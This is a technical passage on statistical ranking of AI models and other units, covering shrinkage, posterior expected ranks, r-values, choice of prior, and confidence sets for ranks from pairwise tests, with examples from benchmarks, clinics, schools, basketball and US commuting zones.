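One error bar per model cannot, in general, serve for every comparison. For example, a table might list two versions of model A and two of model B, all scoring near 80% on the same 500 questions. If the scores of two versions of the same model have a correlation of 0.9, their bars should stop overlapping at a gap of 1.6 points. If other pairs have a correlation of 0.5, theirs should stop overlapping at 3.5 points. Two bars stop overlapping when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-lengths. The half-lengths of the two A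 bars must therefore add up to 1.6 points, as must those of the two B bars, for a total of 3.2. But pairing each A with a different B requires the same four half-lengths to add up to 7.0 points, so no choice of lengths works for every pair. Wang reaches the same general conclusion and recommends that leaderboards publish results for each question so that others can compute the paired errors. Miller advises developers to report the differences themselves, with their standard errors and the correlations between models' scores.

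Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, keep the bars but test every pair separately, with pairing and any correction for multiple comparisons. A program then finds the confidence level at which overlap matches as many of the test results as possible, and flags the pairs where it still doesn't match. They tried this on a study of political bias in the United States with 30 comparisons of interest. Overlap of the original 95% intervals disagreed with the tests on seven of them, while overlap at any level from 81.7% to 86.3% matched all 30. In the table with two versions of each model, some patterns of scores would leave no level that works for every pair, and only the flags would show that the chart was misleading.

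## Shrinkage, and choosing one order from a posterior distribution

Shrinkage takes into account how the other units in the table scored, which the simulation of clinics' ranks did not. If nearly every model scores between 60% and 80%, a newcomer that gets 19 of 20 questions right has probably had some luck.

Shrinkage gives each model a posterior distribution for its true score, but the analyst still has to choose how to order the models. Sorting by posterior mean, by expected rank, or by the probability of being in the top tenth can give different orders, and the best choice depends on how readers want to use the table.

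### The two-stage model

Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, describe the data in two stages. First, each model's true score θ comes from a population distribution. Second, the observed score x equals θ plus a chance error of known size. With normal distributions at both stages,

θ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

x ~ Normal(θ, σ²)

where μ is the average true score in the population, τ is the standard deviation of the true scores, and σ is the standard error of this model's score. All models share μ and τ, but each has its own σ.

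The population distribution takes the place of the flat prior in the clinic simulation, so the posterior density of θ is proportional to

exp( −(θ − μ)² / 2τ² ) × exp( −(x − θ)² / 2σ² )

The exponents add up to a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is also a normal distribution. Completing the square gives its mean and variance:

posterior mean = μ + B × (x − μ)

posterior variance = B × σ²

where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

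B is the fraction of a score's distance from the average that remains after shrinkage. If the standard error equals the spread of the true scores, B is 0.5. If it is a third of the spread, B is 0.9.

For Southmead General, the small fertility clinic with a rate of 21.5%, σ was about as large as the spread of all the published rates. Part of that spread was due to chance, so τ must be smaller than σ. B is therefore less than one half, and the shrunken rate is no higher than about 18%.

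### Estimating the population from the same table

Analysts rarely know μ and τ. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) explains the usual solution by comparison with an "oracle" who knows the population distribution and can therefore make the best possible decisions. An empirical Bayes analysis imitates the oracle by estimating the population from the scores in the table. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about choosing the best arm of an experiment, uses the average of the scores for μ and a method-of-moments estimate for τ². The simplest estimate of this kind relies on the fact that the observed scores vary for two reasons, real differences and chance:

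τ² ≈ variance of the observed scores − average of σ²

For the ten equally good models, with independent standard errors of 1.79 points, this difference is zero on average. In about 56% of such tables it is negative, so the analyst sets τ to zero and all ten models correctly get the same estimated score. In the other 44%, the scores vary by chance more than expected from their standard errors, and shrinkage reduces the false differences without removing them. Ten models are too few to estimate τ well. *Valuing Winners* recommends the method when there are enough units for a reliable estimate and the true values plausibly come from a common distribution.

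Most analysts then treat the estimated population as the true one, which makes the posterior distributions too narrow, particularly in small tables.

### Noisy models and precise models

Consider a population of models with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half have been tested briefly and have a standard error of 1.0. The other half are equally good but have been tested thoroughly and have a standard error of 0.3.

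The observed scores have variance 1 + σ², so the noisy models' scores are more spread out. About 7.9% of the noisy models score above 2.0, compared with 2.8% of the precise ones, and the same percentages score below −2.0. Ranking by raw score therefore puts too many noisy models at both the top and the bottom.

Kenney, He and Gu (2016), in *Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems*, illustrate this with 300 fair coins. They imagine tossing 100 coins six times, 100 eight times and 100 ten times, then ranking all 300 by their share of heads. On average, about two coins will come up heads every time, and three-quarters of such coins will be ones tossed only six times.

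Basketball statistics show the same pattern. *Making the cut* (Henderson and Newton, 2016) looked at free throws by 461 players in the 2013–14 National Basketball Association (NBA) season. Thirteen players never missed, but their median number of attempts was four, compared with a league median of 82.

Ranking by a test statistic has the opposite fault of favoring models with more data. Dividing each score by its standard error measures the strength of the evidence that a model is above average, which depends on the amount of data as well as the model's quality. In the imaginary population, 28% of the precise models have a test statistic above 2.0, compared with only 7.9% of the noisy ones. Among the basketball players, Kevin Durant made 703 of 805 free throws (87.3%) and Brian Roberts made 125 of 133 (94.0%). Tested against the league average of 75.6%, Durant's z-score is 7.7 and Roberts's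 is 4.9. The evidence that Durant is above average is stronger, but Roberts is probably the better free-throw shooter.

Sorting by posterior mean avoids the worst of both faults, but Henderson and Newton point out that it still favours units with precise estimates. In both halves of the imaginary population, 6.7% of models have true scores above 1.5. Shrinkage pulls the noisy estimates closer to the average, so only 1.7% of the models with noisy estimates have a posterior mean above 1.5, compared with 5.9% of those with precise estimates.

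The order of two models from this population can depend on the ranking criterion. Model A scores 2.0 with a standard error of 1.0, and model B scores 1.2 with a standard error of 0.3. For A, the shrinkage factor is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so its posterior mean is 1.00 and its posterior standard deviation is 0.71. For B, the factor is 1 / (1 + 0.09) = 0.92, so its posterior mean is 1.10 and its posterior standard deviation is 0.29. A therefore ranks above B by raw score but below it by posterior mean.

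But A is more likely to be outstanding. The chance that its true score exceeds 1.5 is 24%, against 8% for B. A's posterior distribution is wider, so A is also more likely to be mediocre. Someone who wants a dependable model would choose B, while someone choosing models to test further might start with A.

### The posterior expected rank

If the aim is to estimate ranks, one option is to calculate with the ranks themselves instead of the scores. Laird and Louis (1989), in *Empirical Bayes Ranking Methods*, proposed the *posterior expected rank*, which is the average of a unit's rank over the posterior distribution. Averaging the count of better models turns each model's contribution into a probability, so

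expected rank of k = 1 + Σ P(θ_j > θ_k | data)

where the sum runs over all the other models j. If the posteriors are normal and independent with means m and variances v,

P(θ_j > θ_k | data) = Φ( (m_j − m_k) / √(v_j + v_k) )

The chance that B is better than A is Φ(0.10 / 0.76), or 55%. In a table of just these two models, B's expected rank would be 1.45 and A's 1.55.

Clinic C, which appears to be the best of the three imaginary fertility clinics, has an expected rank of 0.70 × 1 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 = 1.39, based on the simulated probabilities. The other two clinics have expected ranks of 1.89 and 2.72.

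The expected rank has the smallest average squared error of any estimate. Let R be the uncertain true rank and a the reported one. Then

E(a − R)² = Var(R) + (a − E(R))²

The first term doesn't depend on a, and the second is zero when a is the expected rank. For clinic C, reporting 1.39 gives an expected squared error of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.57.

Most tables need whole-number ranks. Lin and colleagues show that sorting the units by expected rank gives the ranking of this kind with the smallest expected squared error. Suppose a table lists unit i below unit j, even though i has the better expected rank. Swapping them reduces the expected squared error by twice the difference in their expected ranks times the difference in their places. Repeating such swaps produces the sorted order.

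Noise pulls expected ranks towards the middle of the table. When the data contain no information about a model, its expected rank among K models is (K + 1)/2. If the ten equally good models get nearly identical posteriors, their expected ranks are all close to 5.5. Readers can then see that the order means little, which ranks of 1 to 10 would hide.

Laird and Louis tried the method on 18 British secondary schools, which they ranked by the predicted achievement of a pupil with a given verbal reasoning score. For a pupil with a score of 85, school 17 came first on the raw estimates, with a predicted result of 36.1 compared with 20.6 for the second school. But school 17's own pupils had much higher reasoning scores than 85, so the prediction was an extrapolation, with a standard error of 12.6. Shrinkage reduced the prediction to 9.6 and moved the school to 14th. Its expected rank was 11.3, with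 a standard deviation of 5.4 places.

The shrunken prediction was even below the population mean of 12.1. Shrinking a single score per unit can't move an estimate past the average, but Laird and Louis shrank both an intercept and a slope for each school, and a prediction that combines the two can end up past it.

Schools 18 and 2 also changed places when Laird and Louis sorted by expected rank instead of posterior mean. School 18 had a posterior mean of 12.8 and school 2 had 12.3, but school 18's standard deviation was more than twice as large. Its expected rank was 5.4, slightly worse than school 2's 5.1.

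For a pupil with a reasoning score of 110, school 17 ranked first by every method, with an expected rank of 1.5. When Laird and Louis allowed for the error in estimating the population distribution, the school's expected rank became 2.7 and the standard deviation of its rank at least tripled. A simulated rank interval from the uncorrected posterior would have been much too narrow for this school.

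### Choosing a top group

Squared error counts a mistake in the middle of the table as much as a mistake of the same size at the top. But a company that wants to test the best 20% of models more closely needs a list that includes as many of the true top 20% as possible. The expected number of correct choices is the sum of the listed models' chances of being in the true top 20%, so the best list is the models with the highest chances. Lin and colleagues rank units this way for any chosen top fraction.

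They compared the methods in simulations with 200 units, in which the typical sampling variance equalled the variance of the true scores. When the largest standard error was ten times the smallest, ranking by raw score gave a root-mean-square error of 51 places, compared with 82 for a random order. Sorting by expected rank reduced the error to 46 places, and sorting by posterior mean did almost as well.

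The top-fraction ranks were only slightly better at identifying the top units. In the same simulations, a list of the top 40 units contained an average of 16.9 that did not belong there, compared with 17.4 when expected ranks were used. The top-fraction ranks also had a larger typical error across the whole table, 49 places instead of 46. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend expected ranks for general use, and top-fraction ranks when the main goal is to pick out one end of the table.

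Their results also show that even the best method makes large errors when the data are noisy. Its error is 46 places in a table of 200, and about 17 of the 40 units on the best possible list don't belong there. Accuracy improves only slowly as the noise falls. In simulations with a sampling variance one-third as large as the variance of the true scores, a unit had to be in roughly the top 3% of the estimated ranking to have a 95% chance of truly being in the top 20%.

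Lin and colleagues found the same problem in death rates at 3,173 American dialysis centres. They used data for 1998 to try to identify the 20% of centres with the highest mortality after adjusting for patients' characteristics. The best classification made 64% as many errors as one made without any data. For centres ranked in the worst 10%, the chance of truly being in the worst 20% was as low as 45%. Using four years of data raised that minimum to 57%. Lin and colleagues advised evaluators to moderate their rewards and scrutiny accordingly, and to publish a measure of expected error with any ranking.

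Gu and Koenker (2022), in *Invidious Comparisons*, reach a similar conclusion about selecting the top 10%. If the true scores and the errors are normal with equal variance, slightly more than half of the selected units don't belong in the top 10%. This happens even if the analyst knows the population distribution exactly, because the noise makes it hard to "distinguish the meritorious from the merely lucky". When the variance of the true scores is five times that of the errors, about 30% of the selections are wrong, and most of those units fall just short of the top 10%.

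Gu and Koenker respond by limiting the expected share of wrong selections as well as the length of the list. With noisy data, the list may then be much shorter than 10% of the table. This seems sensible when a place on the list brings a reward, but less so when the list only determines which models to test next, since a wrong inclusion does little harm there.

They also warn against selecting units by how strong the evidence is that they are better than some ordinary value. In one of their examples, 85% of units have a true value of −1, 10% have 0.5 and 5% have 5, and the standard errors range from 0.5 to 4. The aim is to find the top 5% with no more than 10% of selections wrong. Sorting by the probability that the true value is above zero found 39% of the top units, while sorting by the probability of being in the top 5% found 69%. The first method ranked units with small but precisely measured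 advantages too high.

### Lists of every length

A ranking built for the top 20% may not be the best one for the top 5%. For example, model A is more likely than model B to have a true score above any cutoff higher than 1.17, but B is more likely to be above any lower cutoff. In this population, 12% of true scores exceed 1.17, so A is more likely to belong in any top group smaller than 12%, and B in any larger one.

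Henderson and Newton's *r-value* combines the lists of all lengths into one order. For each fraction α, the analyst ranks the units by their probability of truly belonging to the top α, then lists the top fraction α of that ranking. A unit's r-value is the smallest α for which it appears on the list, so a unit with an r-value of 0.05 just makes the list built for the top 5%. Under the model's assumptions, sorting by r-value gives the largest expected overlap between the reported list and the true one, whatever the length of the list.

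The table compares the orders for A and B, assuming the population described above, in which half the models have a standard error of 1.0 and half have 0.3.

| Order by | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.0 | 1.2 | A |
| Test statistic | 2.0 | 4.0 | B |
| Posterior mean | 1.00 | 1.10 | B |
| Expected number of better models among 100 others | 20.7 | 14.5 | B |
| Chance of a true score above 1.5 | 24% | 8% | A |
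| r-value (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.11 | A |

In the basketball data, r-values and posterior means mostly agreed, but r-values penalized players less for having few attempts. Mike Muscala, who made all 14 of his free throws, ranked 34th by posterior mean and eighth by r-value. Halfway through the season, Brian Roberts had made all 18 of his and ranked 12th by posterior mean and second by r-value. He ended the season with the highest percentage among players with at least 125 successful free throws. One player is weak evidence, but Henderson and Newton also simulated the players' true abilities from the full season's data, and midseason r-values identified the best shooters more successfully than posterior means or raw percentages did.

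### When the orders agree

All these methods give the same order if the posterior distributions never cross, meaning that for any two models, the same one is at least as likely as the other to exceed a cutoff, wherever the cutoff is set. The methods order A and B differently because the two models' distributions cross at 1.17. Normal distributions don't cross when all the models have the same standard error. Laird and Louis proved that the orders agree for raw scores, posterior means and expected ranks, and Lin and colleagues extended the result to the ranks for a top fraction.

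The choice of method therefore matters less on a fixed benchmark than on many other tables. On SWE-bench Verified, every model attempts the same 500 tasks. If the analyst uses the same beta prior for every model and treats their errors as independent, a model that completes more tasks is more likely to exceed any given cutoff, so all the methods rank the models by tasks completed. Shrinkage doesn't change this order, but it lowers the leader's estimated score, which helps correct for the winner's curse.

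The order can change if models have very different amounts of data, such as when a leaderboard adds a model with only a few votes or combines results from tests of different lengths.

### Small and new entrants

A developer might object that shrinkage penalises new models. If a new model and an established one have the same above-average score, the new model gets a lower posterior mean only because fewer people have tested it.

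The objection is partly right. Shrinkage lowers the estimate of a new model that really is excellent, though it also raises the estimates of newcomers that score below average, so it doesn't lower new models' scores in general. But the usual alternatives are worse. Ranking by raw scores puts lucky newcomers at the top, and requiring a minimum amount of data excludes good ones. ESPN's free-throw ranking, for example, included only players who had made at least 125 free throws. This excluded Ray Allen, who had made 105 of 116 and ranked eighth by posterior mean. The effect of shrinkage also fades as data accumulate. Until then, a table can show the uncertainty by printing each model's chance of being in the top group next to its expected rank.

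The objection is stronger if new models are better on average than old ones. The two-stage model assumes that an AI model's standard error carries no information about its quality, an assumption Gu and Koenker call critical to their derivations when the standard errors are known. As the technology improves, new models tend to have higher true scores and less data, so shrinking their scores towards the average of all models underestimates them.

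One remedy is to shrink each model towards the average for similar models, such as those released in the same period. If the average for recent models is 0.5 instead of 0, A's posterior mean becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 1.25. Model B, which is older, would stay at 1.10, so A would overtake it. But two models with identical results could get different estimates because of their release dates. That is reasonable for predicting performance, though it may look unfair in a competition.

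A more general version uses regression to predict each unit's score from its characteristics. However, the regression may be wrong, and the usual way of fitting it gives the most weight to units with small standard errors. Henderson and Hartman (2025), in *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking*, study this problem for tables that rank schools or hospitals after adjusting for such characteristics. They choose the regression coefficients that minimize the estimated squared error in the units' percentile ranks.

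Henderson and Hartman simulated data in three settings. One had a missing characteristic, one had curved relationships that the regression treated as straight lines, and one copied conditions from a study of 862 American schools. Their method had the smallest error in all three. The most informative comparison is with the same ranking formula using conventionally fitted coefficients, because only the fitting differs. In the first setting, the advantage grew as the missing characteristic became more important.

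### When the population distribution is wrong

A normal prior has light tails, so it gives very large values extremely low probability. Using one therefore treats a very high score as mostly luck and shrinks it heavily. If the table contains a real breakthrough, that model's score may be shrunk too much.

Kenney and colleagues analyse the problem with an approximation for small standard errors. If π is the density of the prior,

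posterior mean ≈ x − λ(x) × σ², where λ(x) = −π′(x) / π(x)

For a normal prior with mean zero, λ(x) is x/τ², so the penalty for noise grows with the score. For an exponential prior, the penalty is constant. For a prior with heavier tails, it falls towards zero as scores rise.

Suppose one model scores 5.0 with a standard error of 1.0, and another scores 2.8 with a standard error of 0.3. With the normal prior used for A and B, their posterior means are 2.5 and 2.6, so the second model ranks higher. With an exponential prior and λ = 1, the posterior means are 4.0 and 2.7, and the order reverses. Kenney and colleagues found a similar case in a study of gene variants and type 2 diabetes, where a normal prior placed one variant with a large and clearly significant effect below many variants with tiny effects.

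A prior whose tails are too heavy is safer than one whose tails are too light. Kenney and colleagues calculate that tails that are too heavy do no worse than ranking by raw scores, at least when standard errors are small, but if the tails are too light, the loss can grow without limit in extreme cases. They recommend an exponential prior as a safe general choice. Henderson and Newton found that r-values also performed worse when they assumed a normal population and the true one had much heavier tails.

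More data can make up for a poor choice of prior. Kenney (2019) proves in *Consistency of Ranking Estimators* that a broad class of methods approaches the correct ranking even with the wrong prior, provided that the prior's tails are not too light and the errors shrink fast enough as the number of units grows.

Another option is to estimate the distribution of true scores from the data, without assuming that it is normal. Gu and Koenker use the distribution that makes the observed scores most probable. This nonparametric estimate is always a set of separate points with a probability attached to each, and there are usually far fewer points than units. It works well for thousands of dialysis centres, but a leaderboard with 30 models contains little information about the tails. An analyst can at least compute the order with both a normal and an exponential prior, and report any models that change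 places.

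## Confidence sets for ranks, built from pairwise tests

To build a confidence set for a model's rank, the analyst tests each pair of models, identifies the differences too large to attribute to chance, and works out which ranks are still possible for that model. The set contains the model's true rank with a stated frequency, whatever the true scores are. Unlike shrinkage, this method does not require assuming or estimating a distribution of true scores.

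### Counting the models above and below

Suppose that tests find three of ten models significantly better than model X and five significantly worse. X has at least three models above it, so its true rank is fourth at best. It has at least five below it, so its true rank is fifth at worst. In a table of M models,

best possible rank = 1 + number of significantly better models

worst possible rank = M − number of significantly worse models

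Any model that the tests cannot separate from X could rank above or below it, so each such model widens X's set by one place. This count gave Trenton its range of second to fourth among the five American areas. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, apply the same method to 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In one of their analyses, three different models could be fourth.

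The counts can be wrong only if a test separates two tied models or puts two models in the wrong order. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one such mistake in a set of tests. Mogstad and colleagues stress that it has to include wrong directions as well as false differences, because a rank depends on which of two models is better. If the rate is at most 5% for the tests used to build a rank set, the set contains the true rank at least 95% of the time. The probability is often higher than 95%, because a mistake doesn't always make the count wrong. For example, the tests might wrongly place one model above X but miss another that really is better, and X's best possible rank would still be correct.

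The number of tests in the family depends on what the reader wants to know. A developer who cares only about its own model needs *marginal coverage*, which means that in 95% of repeated samples, that model's set contains its true rank. The family then includes only the M − 1 comparisons with that model. Someone who reads the whole table needs *simultaneous coverage*, which means that in 95% of repeated samples, every model's set contains its true rank. This requires testing all M(M − 1)/2 pairs, with a stricter significance threshold for each test.

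### Holm's procedure

Suppose five models, A to E, have scores of 12, 7.5, 7, 6.5 and 3. Each score has a standard error of 1 and the errors are independent, so the difference between any two scores has a standard error of 1.41.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, limits the family-wise error rate using only the tests' p-values. (For a one-sided test, the p-value is the chance of a lead at least this large if the two models were tied.) In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini apply it twice to each model, allowing a 2.5% risk of error each time. One round looks for better models and the other for worse ones. Each round sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 2.5% divided by the number of rivals, the next with 2.5% divided by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that is too large. With four rivals, the thresholds are:

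| Step | p-value must be below | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63% | 3.53 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.39 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 3.17 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 2.77 |

The thresholds can rise because each correct finding leaves fewer chances for a mistake. Suppose that three of the four rivals are not really better than the model in question. Only one correct finding is possible, so the first mistake must come at step 1 or 2, where the threshold is at most 2.5% / 3. The chance that any of those three rivals' p-values falls below that is at most 3 × 2.5% / 3, or 2.5%.

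A leads every other model by at least 4.5 points, so its confidence set contains only first place. B and C are each more than 3.53 points below A and more than 3.53 above E, so their sets run from second to fourth. D is 5.5 points below A but only 3.5 above E, just short of the first threshold of 3.53. The test therefore does not count E as worse than D, and D's set runs from second to fifth.

For E's own set, the gaps to the four better models are 9, 4.5, 4 and 3.5 points. Each clears its threshold, so E must be fifth. The 3.5-point gap between D and E clears its threshold this time because the procedure tests it last, when the threshold has fallen to 2.77.

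### Why marginal sets cannot be read together

The procedure limits the risk of error for each set separately, so it gives a weaker guarantee for conclusions that combine sets. For example, concluding that D is second to fourth because E must be fifth depends on both sets being right. In general, five sets with 95% marginal coverage are guaranteed to all be right only 75% of the time, since each can add 5 percentage points to the risk that at least one is wrong.

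The shortfall is usually smaller than that because the sets tend to be wrong at the same time. If all five models were equally good, about 9% of tables would contain at least one wrong Holm set, but the problem grows with the number of entries. If the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified were all equally good, each entry's set would still have at most a 5% chance of being wrong, but about two-thirds of tables would contain at least one wrong set.

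Choosing a model after seeing the results causes the same problem. A journalist who searches 173 marginal sets for the most striking one is more likely to quote a wrong set than someone who chose a model beforehand. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that marginal coverage does not support selection after ranking.

### Tukey's test for the whole table

Tukey's "honest significant difference" test controls the error for all pairs at once. It uses the distance between the highest and lowest scores, which averaged 5.5 points for the ten equally good models. If five models with standard errors of 1 were equally good, their highest and lowest scores would differ by more than 3.86 points in 5% of tables. No other pair can be further apart, so an analyst who separates only models more than 3.86 points apart has at most a 5% chance of separating any two equally good models.

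Al Mohamad and colleagues turn these tests into rank sets by counting as before. When standard errors differ between models, they divide each gap by its standard error and compare the result with the 95th percentile of the largest such ratio that would occur if all the models were equally good.

In the five-model example, A is still first, B and C second to fourth, and D second to fifth. E's set becomes fourth or fifth, because the 3.5-point gap to D is now too small to separate them. Each pair has a single test result, which applies to both models' sets. Readers can combine the sets freely, for example by listing every model whose set includes first place as a possible best and every model whose set includes second place as a possible runner-up, with 95% confidence in all the lists together.

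This extra freedom requires larger gaps between scores in a long table. Suppose that all 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified had standard errors of 1.8 points, and that the errors of each pair had a correlation of 0.5. Holm's first step would require a gap of 6.5 points to separate two entries, and Tukey's test would require 8.1, compared with 3.5 for a single comparison chosen in advance.

Al Mohamad and colleagues prove that the sets have exactly 95% simultaneous coverage when all the models are tied. Otherwise the coverage is higher, so the sets are wider than they need to be. If the analyst assumes that no two models are tied, each set needs to cover only one true rank, and they show how to lower the critical value until worst-case coverage falls to 95%. The rank sets remain valid, but the 95% guarantee that every claim of the form "A is better than B" is correct no longer holds.

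### Testing whole orderings

Tukey's test compares one pair at a time, so it can miss evidence spread over several models. Suppose four models each score 3.6 and a fifth scores 0, again with standard errors of 1. No gap reaches 3.86, so the fifth model's confidence set includes every rank from first to last. Yet if the fifth model were truly the best, it would be unlikely to score 3.6 below all four others.

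*Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2018) tests complete orderings instead. Three models have 13 possible orderings if ties are allowed: one with all three tied, six with two tied, and six with no ties. Exactly one of the 13 is true, and only rejecting that one would be a mistake, so the analyst can test each at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. A model's rank set contains every place it occupies in the orderings that are not rejected.

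The authors use a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how far the scores would have to move to fit an ordering. When every standard error is 1, this measure is the sum of the squared distances. The closest fit that puts the fifth model first or tied for first gives all five models a true score of 2.88. The sum is then 4 × 0.72² + 2.88², or 10.4. This exceeds 9.49, the critical value for five tied models, so the test rules out first place for the fifth model at the 5% level.

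Tukey's test does better when the evidence is concentrated in one pair. If the scores are 3.9, 1.95, 1.95, 1.95 and 0, Tukey's test separates the top model from the bottom one, but the sum of squares for testing whether all five models are tied is only 7.6, which is not significant. In the paper's simulations, neither test was always better, and the likelihood-ratio test did best when true scores were close together or the data were noisy.

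The number of orderings grows from 13 for three models to 541 for five and about 102 million for ten. Al Mohamad and colleagues found shortcuts that make the exact calculation practical for up to about 50 models, and a faster approximation that puts bounds on the answer. Tukey's test is much simpler for a leaderboard with hundreds of entries.

### Critical values from the bootstrap

The two tests involving D and E in Holm's procedure are not independent of the others. Every comparison with D uses D's score, so if that score is low by chance, D will look bad in all of them. Holm's procedure has to allow for the worst possible dependence between the tests, so it is stricter than necessary here.

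Mogstad and colleagues estimate the relationship from the data. For one model's marginal set, the procedure is:

1. Resample the data and recompute the model's difference from every rival.
2. Subtract the original differences, so that only chance variation is left, and divide each by its standard error.
3. Record the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat many times. The 95% point of the recorded values is the critical value.

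For simultaneous sets, step 1 covers all pairs of models. When models answer the same questions, the analyst resamples whole questions, so the method does not need independence or equal standard errors.

In the five-model example, the critical value for a marginal set is 2.44 standard errors of the difference, or 3.45 points, compared with 3.53 points at Holm's first step. The lower threshold is just enough to separate D from E, so D's marginal set shrinks to ranks 2 through 4. The simultaneous critical value is the same as Tukey's, because the example satisfies all of Tukey's assumptions.

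The method can also proceed in steps. After the first round, it drops the rejected hypotheses and computes a smaller critical value for the rest. Al Mohamad and colleagues avoided step-down versions of Tukey's test because nobody had proved that these versions guard against putting two models in the wrong order. Mogstad and colleagues solve this by testing "A is no better than B" and "B is no better than A" as separate hypotheses. After rejecting one, they keep the other in the family, although this reduces the gain from the extra steps. In one of their simulations with 100 competitors, the extra steps shortened the leader's confidence set from an average of 8.9 places to 7.0, but in most of the others the improvement was small.

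The table compares the sets for the five models. Its last column uses a method by Klein and colleagues, which computes intervals that cover all five true scores at once and counts only the pairs whose intervals do not overlap.

| Model | Score | Holm, marginal | Bootstrap, marginal | Tukey, simultaneous | No overlap, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| B | 7.5 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 1–5 |
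| C | 7 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 1–5 |
| D | 6.5 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 2–5 | 2–5 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 2–5 |

The overlap method requires a gap of 5.14 points because it also supports precise statements about the scores themselves, which a ranking doesn't need. Mogstad and colleagues prove that when standard errors are equal, the overlap method's confidence sets are never narrower than their own. In their simulations, some were almost twice as wide.

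### Why resampled ranks fail when models are tied

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) bootstraps ranks to get the "range of ranks" in its international comparison of school pupils. Xie, Singh and Zhang found in 2009, as Hall and Miller did, that this method can fail when items are tied or nearly tied.

Mogstad and colleagues give a short proof for the case where all models are equally good. Because the models tie, each one's best true rank is first. A one-sided 95% set runs from the 5% point of a model's simulated ranks down to last place, so it includes first place only if the model comes first in at least 5% of the simulations.

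With two models, this condition holds in exactly the intended 95% of datasets. With more models, the simulated score has to beat all the others, including the score of the model that was luckiest in the original data. The condition fails for any model that trails the luckiest one by more than 2.33 standard errors, which happens often in a long table. Coverage is therefore at most 77% for ten tied models and 44% for 100, and it approaches zero as the table grows. Collecting more data does not help, because the gaps and the standard errors shrink together.

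The bootstrap still works for critical values, because the differences between scores vary smoothly, without the jumps that ranks make.

Neuhof and Benjamini simulated leaderboards with 10 or 30 models. Bootstrap intervals contained the true rank 98.4% of the time without ties, but only 66.1% with ties. Sets built with Holm's correction contained it 99.9% of the time without ties and 98.4% with them. Holm's coverage is high partly because the correction is strict, but coverage near 100% is also natural when models are far apart, since even the narrowest possible set, a single rank, can then be correct in nearly every sample.

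*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) describes two ways to repair the bootstrap. Hall and Miller proposed smaller resamples, like those that Xu and colleagues used on SWE-bench Verified. Xie, Singh and Zhang replaced the sudden jump in a rank with a smooth curve, so that a model only slightly ahead of another counts as partly above it. The first repair requires choosing a resample size and the second requires choosing the curve's width, whereas pairwise tests require neither choice.

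### The Bayesian reply

Credible intervals for ranks simulated from a posterior with a flat prior have the same poor coverage under ties. A Bayesian can reply that these intervals are meant for a different purpose, to show which ranks are plausible given the data and the prior. If true scores follow the prior, 95% credible intervals contain the true rank at least 95% of the time, averaged over models that are well separated and models that are close together.

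Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues point out that a continuous prior gives exact ties zero probability, so a Bayesian who uses one assumes that the case where coverage is worst won't occur. Chandra and Xie object that there is no agreed prior for ranks. In many problems, credible and confidence intervals agree in large samples whatever the prior, but the theorem behind this agreement does not extend to discrete quantities such as ranks.

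The Bayesian reply is reasonable for someone who has a defensible prior. Exact ties between different AI models are unlikely, but near-ties are common at the top of leaderboards, where a flat prior does badly and shrinkage corrects much of the error. With shrinkage, for instance, if the estimated spread of true scores is zero, each of ten tied models has a 95% rank interval from first to tenth. A confidence set is safer when the analyst doesn't trust the prior or has to defend the ranking to competitors who don't.

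### Countries and neighbourhoods

Mogstad and colleagues applied their method to the OECD's 2018 school tests, which cover at least 5,000 15-year-olds per country, and to estimates of upward mobility in American commuting zones (groups of counties). One set of mobility estimates gives the average adult income percentile of children who grew up in a zone with parents at the 25th income percentile. Another uses families who moved between zones to estimate the effect of living in each zone. The table shows simultaneous 95% rank sets for the places with the highest and lowest estimates.

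| Ranking | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, 36 countries | Estonia, 1–6 | Colombia, 35–36 |
| Mobility of residents, 50 largest zones | San Francisco, 1–4 | Charlotte, 48–50 |
| Effect on movers, 50 largest zones | Seattle, 1–44 | New Orleans, 3–50 |

The reading results are fairly clear at the extremes. Mexico and Colombia take the last two places, and only seven countries could be in the top three. Further down, the confidence sets widen quickly. Korea was fifth with 514 points, nine behind Estonia on a scale with a standard deviation of 100, and its true rank could be from first to twelfth. Marginal sets were only slightly narrower at the top, where Estonia's ran from first to fifth.

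The two mobility rankings cover the same 50 zones, but the movers' estimates have much larger standard errors relative to the differences between zones. With the movers' estimates, no zone could be excluded from the top five. In simulations based on these data, the marginal confidence set for the leading zone's rank contained more than 70% of the possible ranks on average. With ten times as much data, the average fell to 14%, or seven ranks.

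Ranking more places also made the results less informative. When Mogstad and colleagues ranked all 741 zones by residents' mobility, they usually could not tell whether a zone belonged in the upper or lower half. The main exceptions were in the Great Plains, where mobility was often high, and the Southeast, where it was often low.

The results matter for a housing experiment in the Seattle area, which helped low-income families move to "high upward-mobility" neighbourhoods. The experimenters had chosen roughly the third of neighbourhoods with the highest estimates. Mogstad and colleagues could not exclude any of the 397 neighbourhoods from the true top third, even the one with the lowest estimate. At most 30% of the 78,606 pairs differed significantly, even before correction for multiple comparisons.

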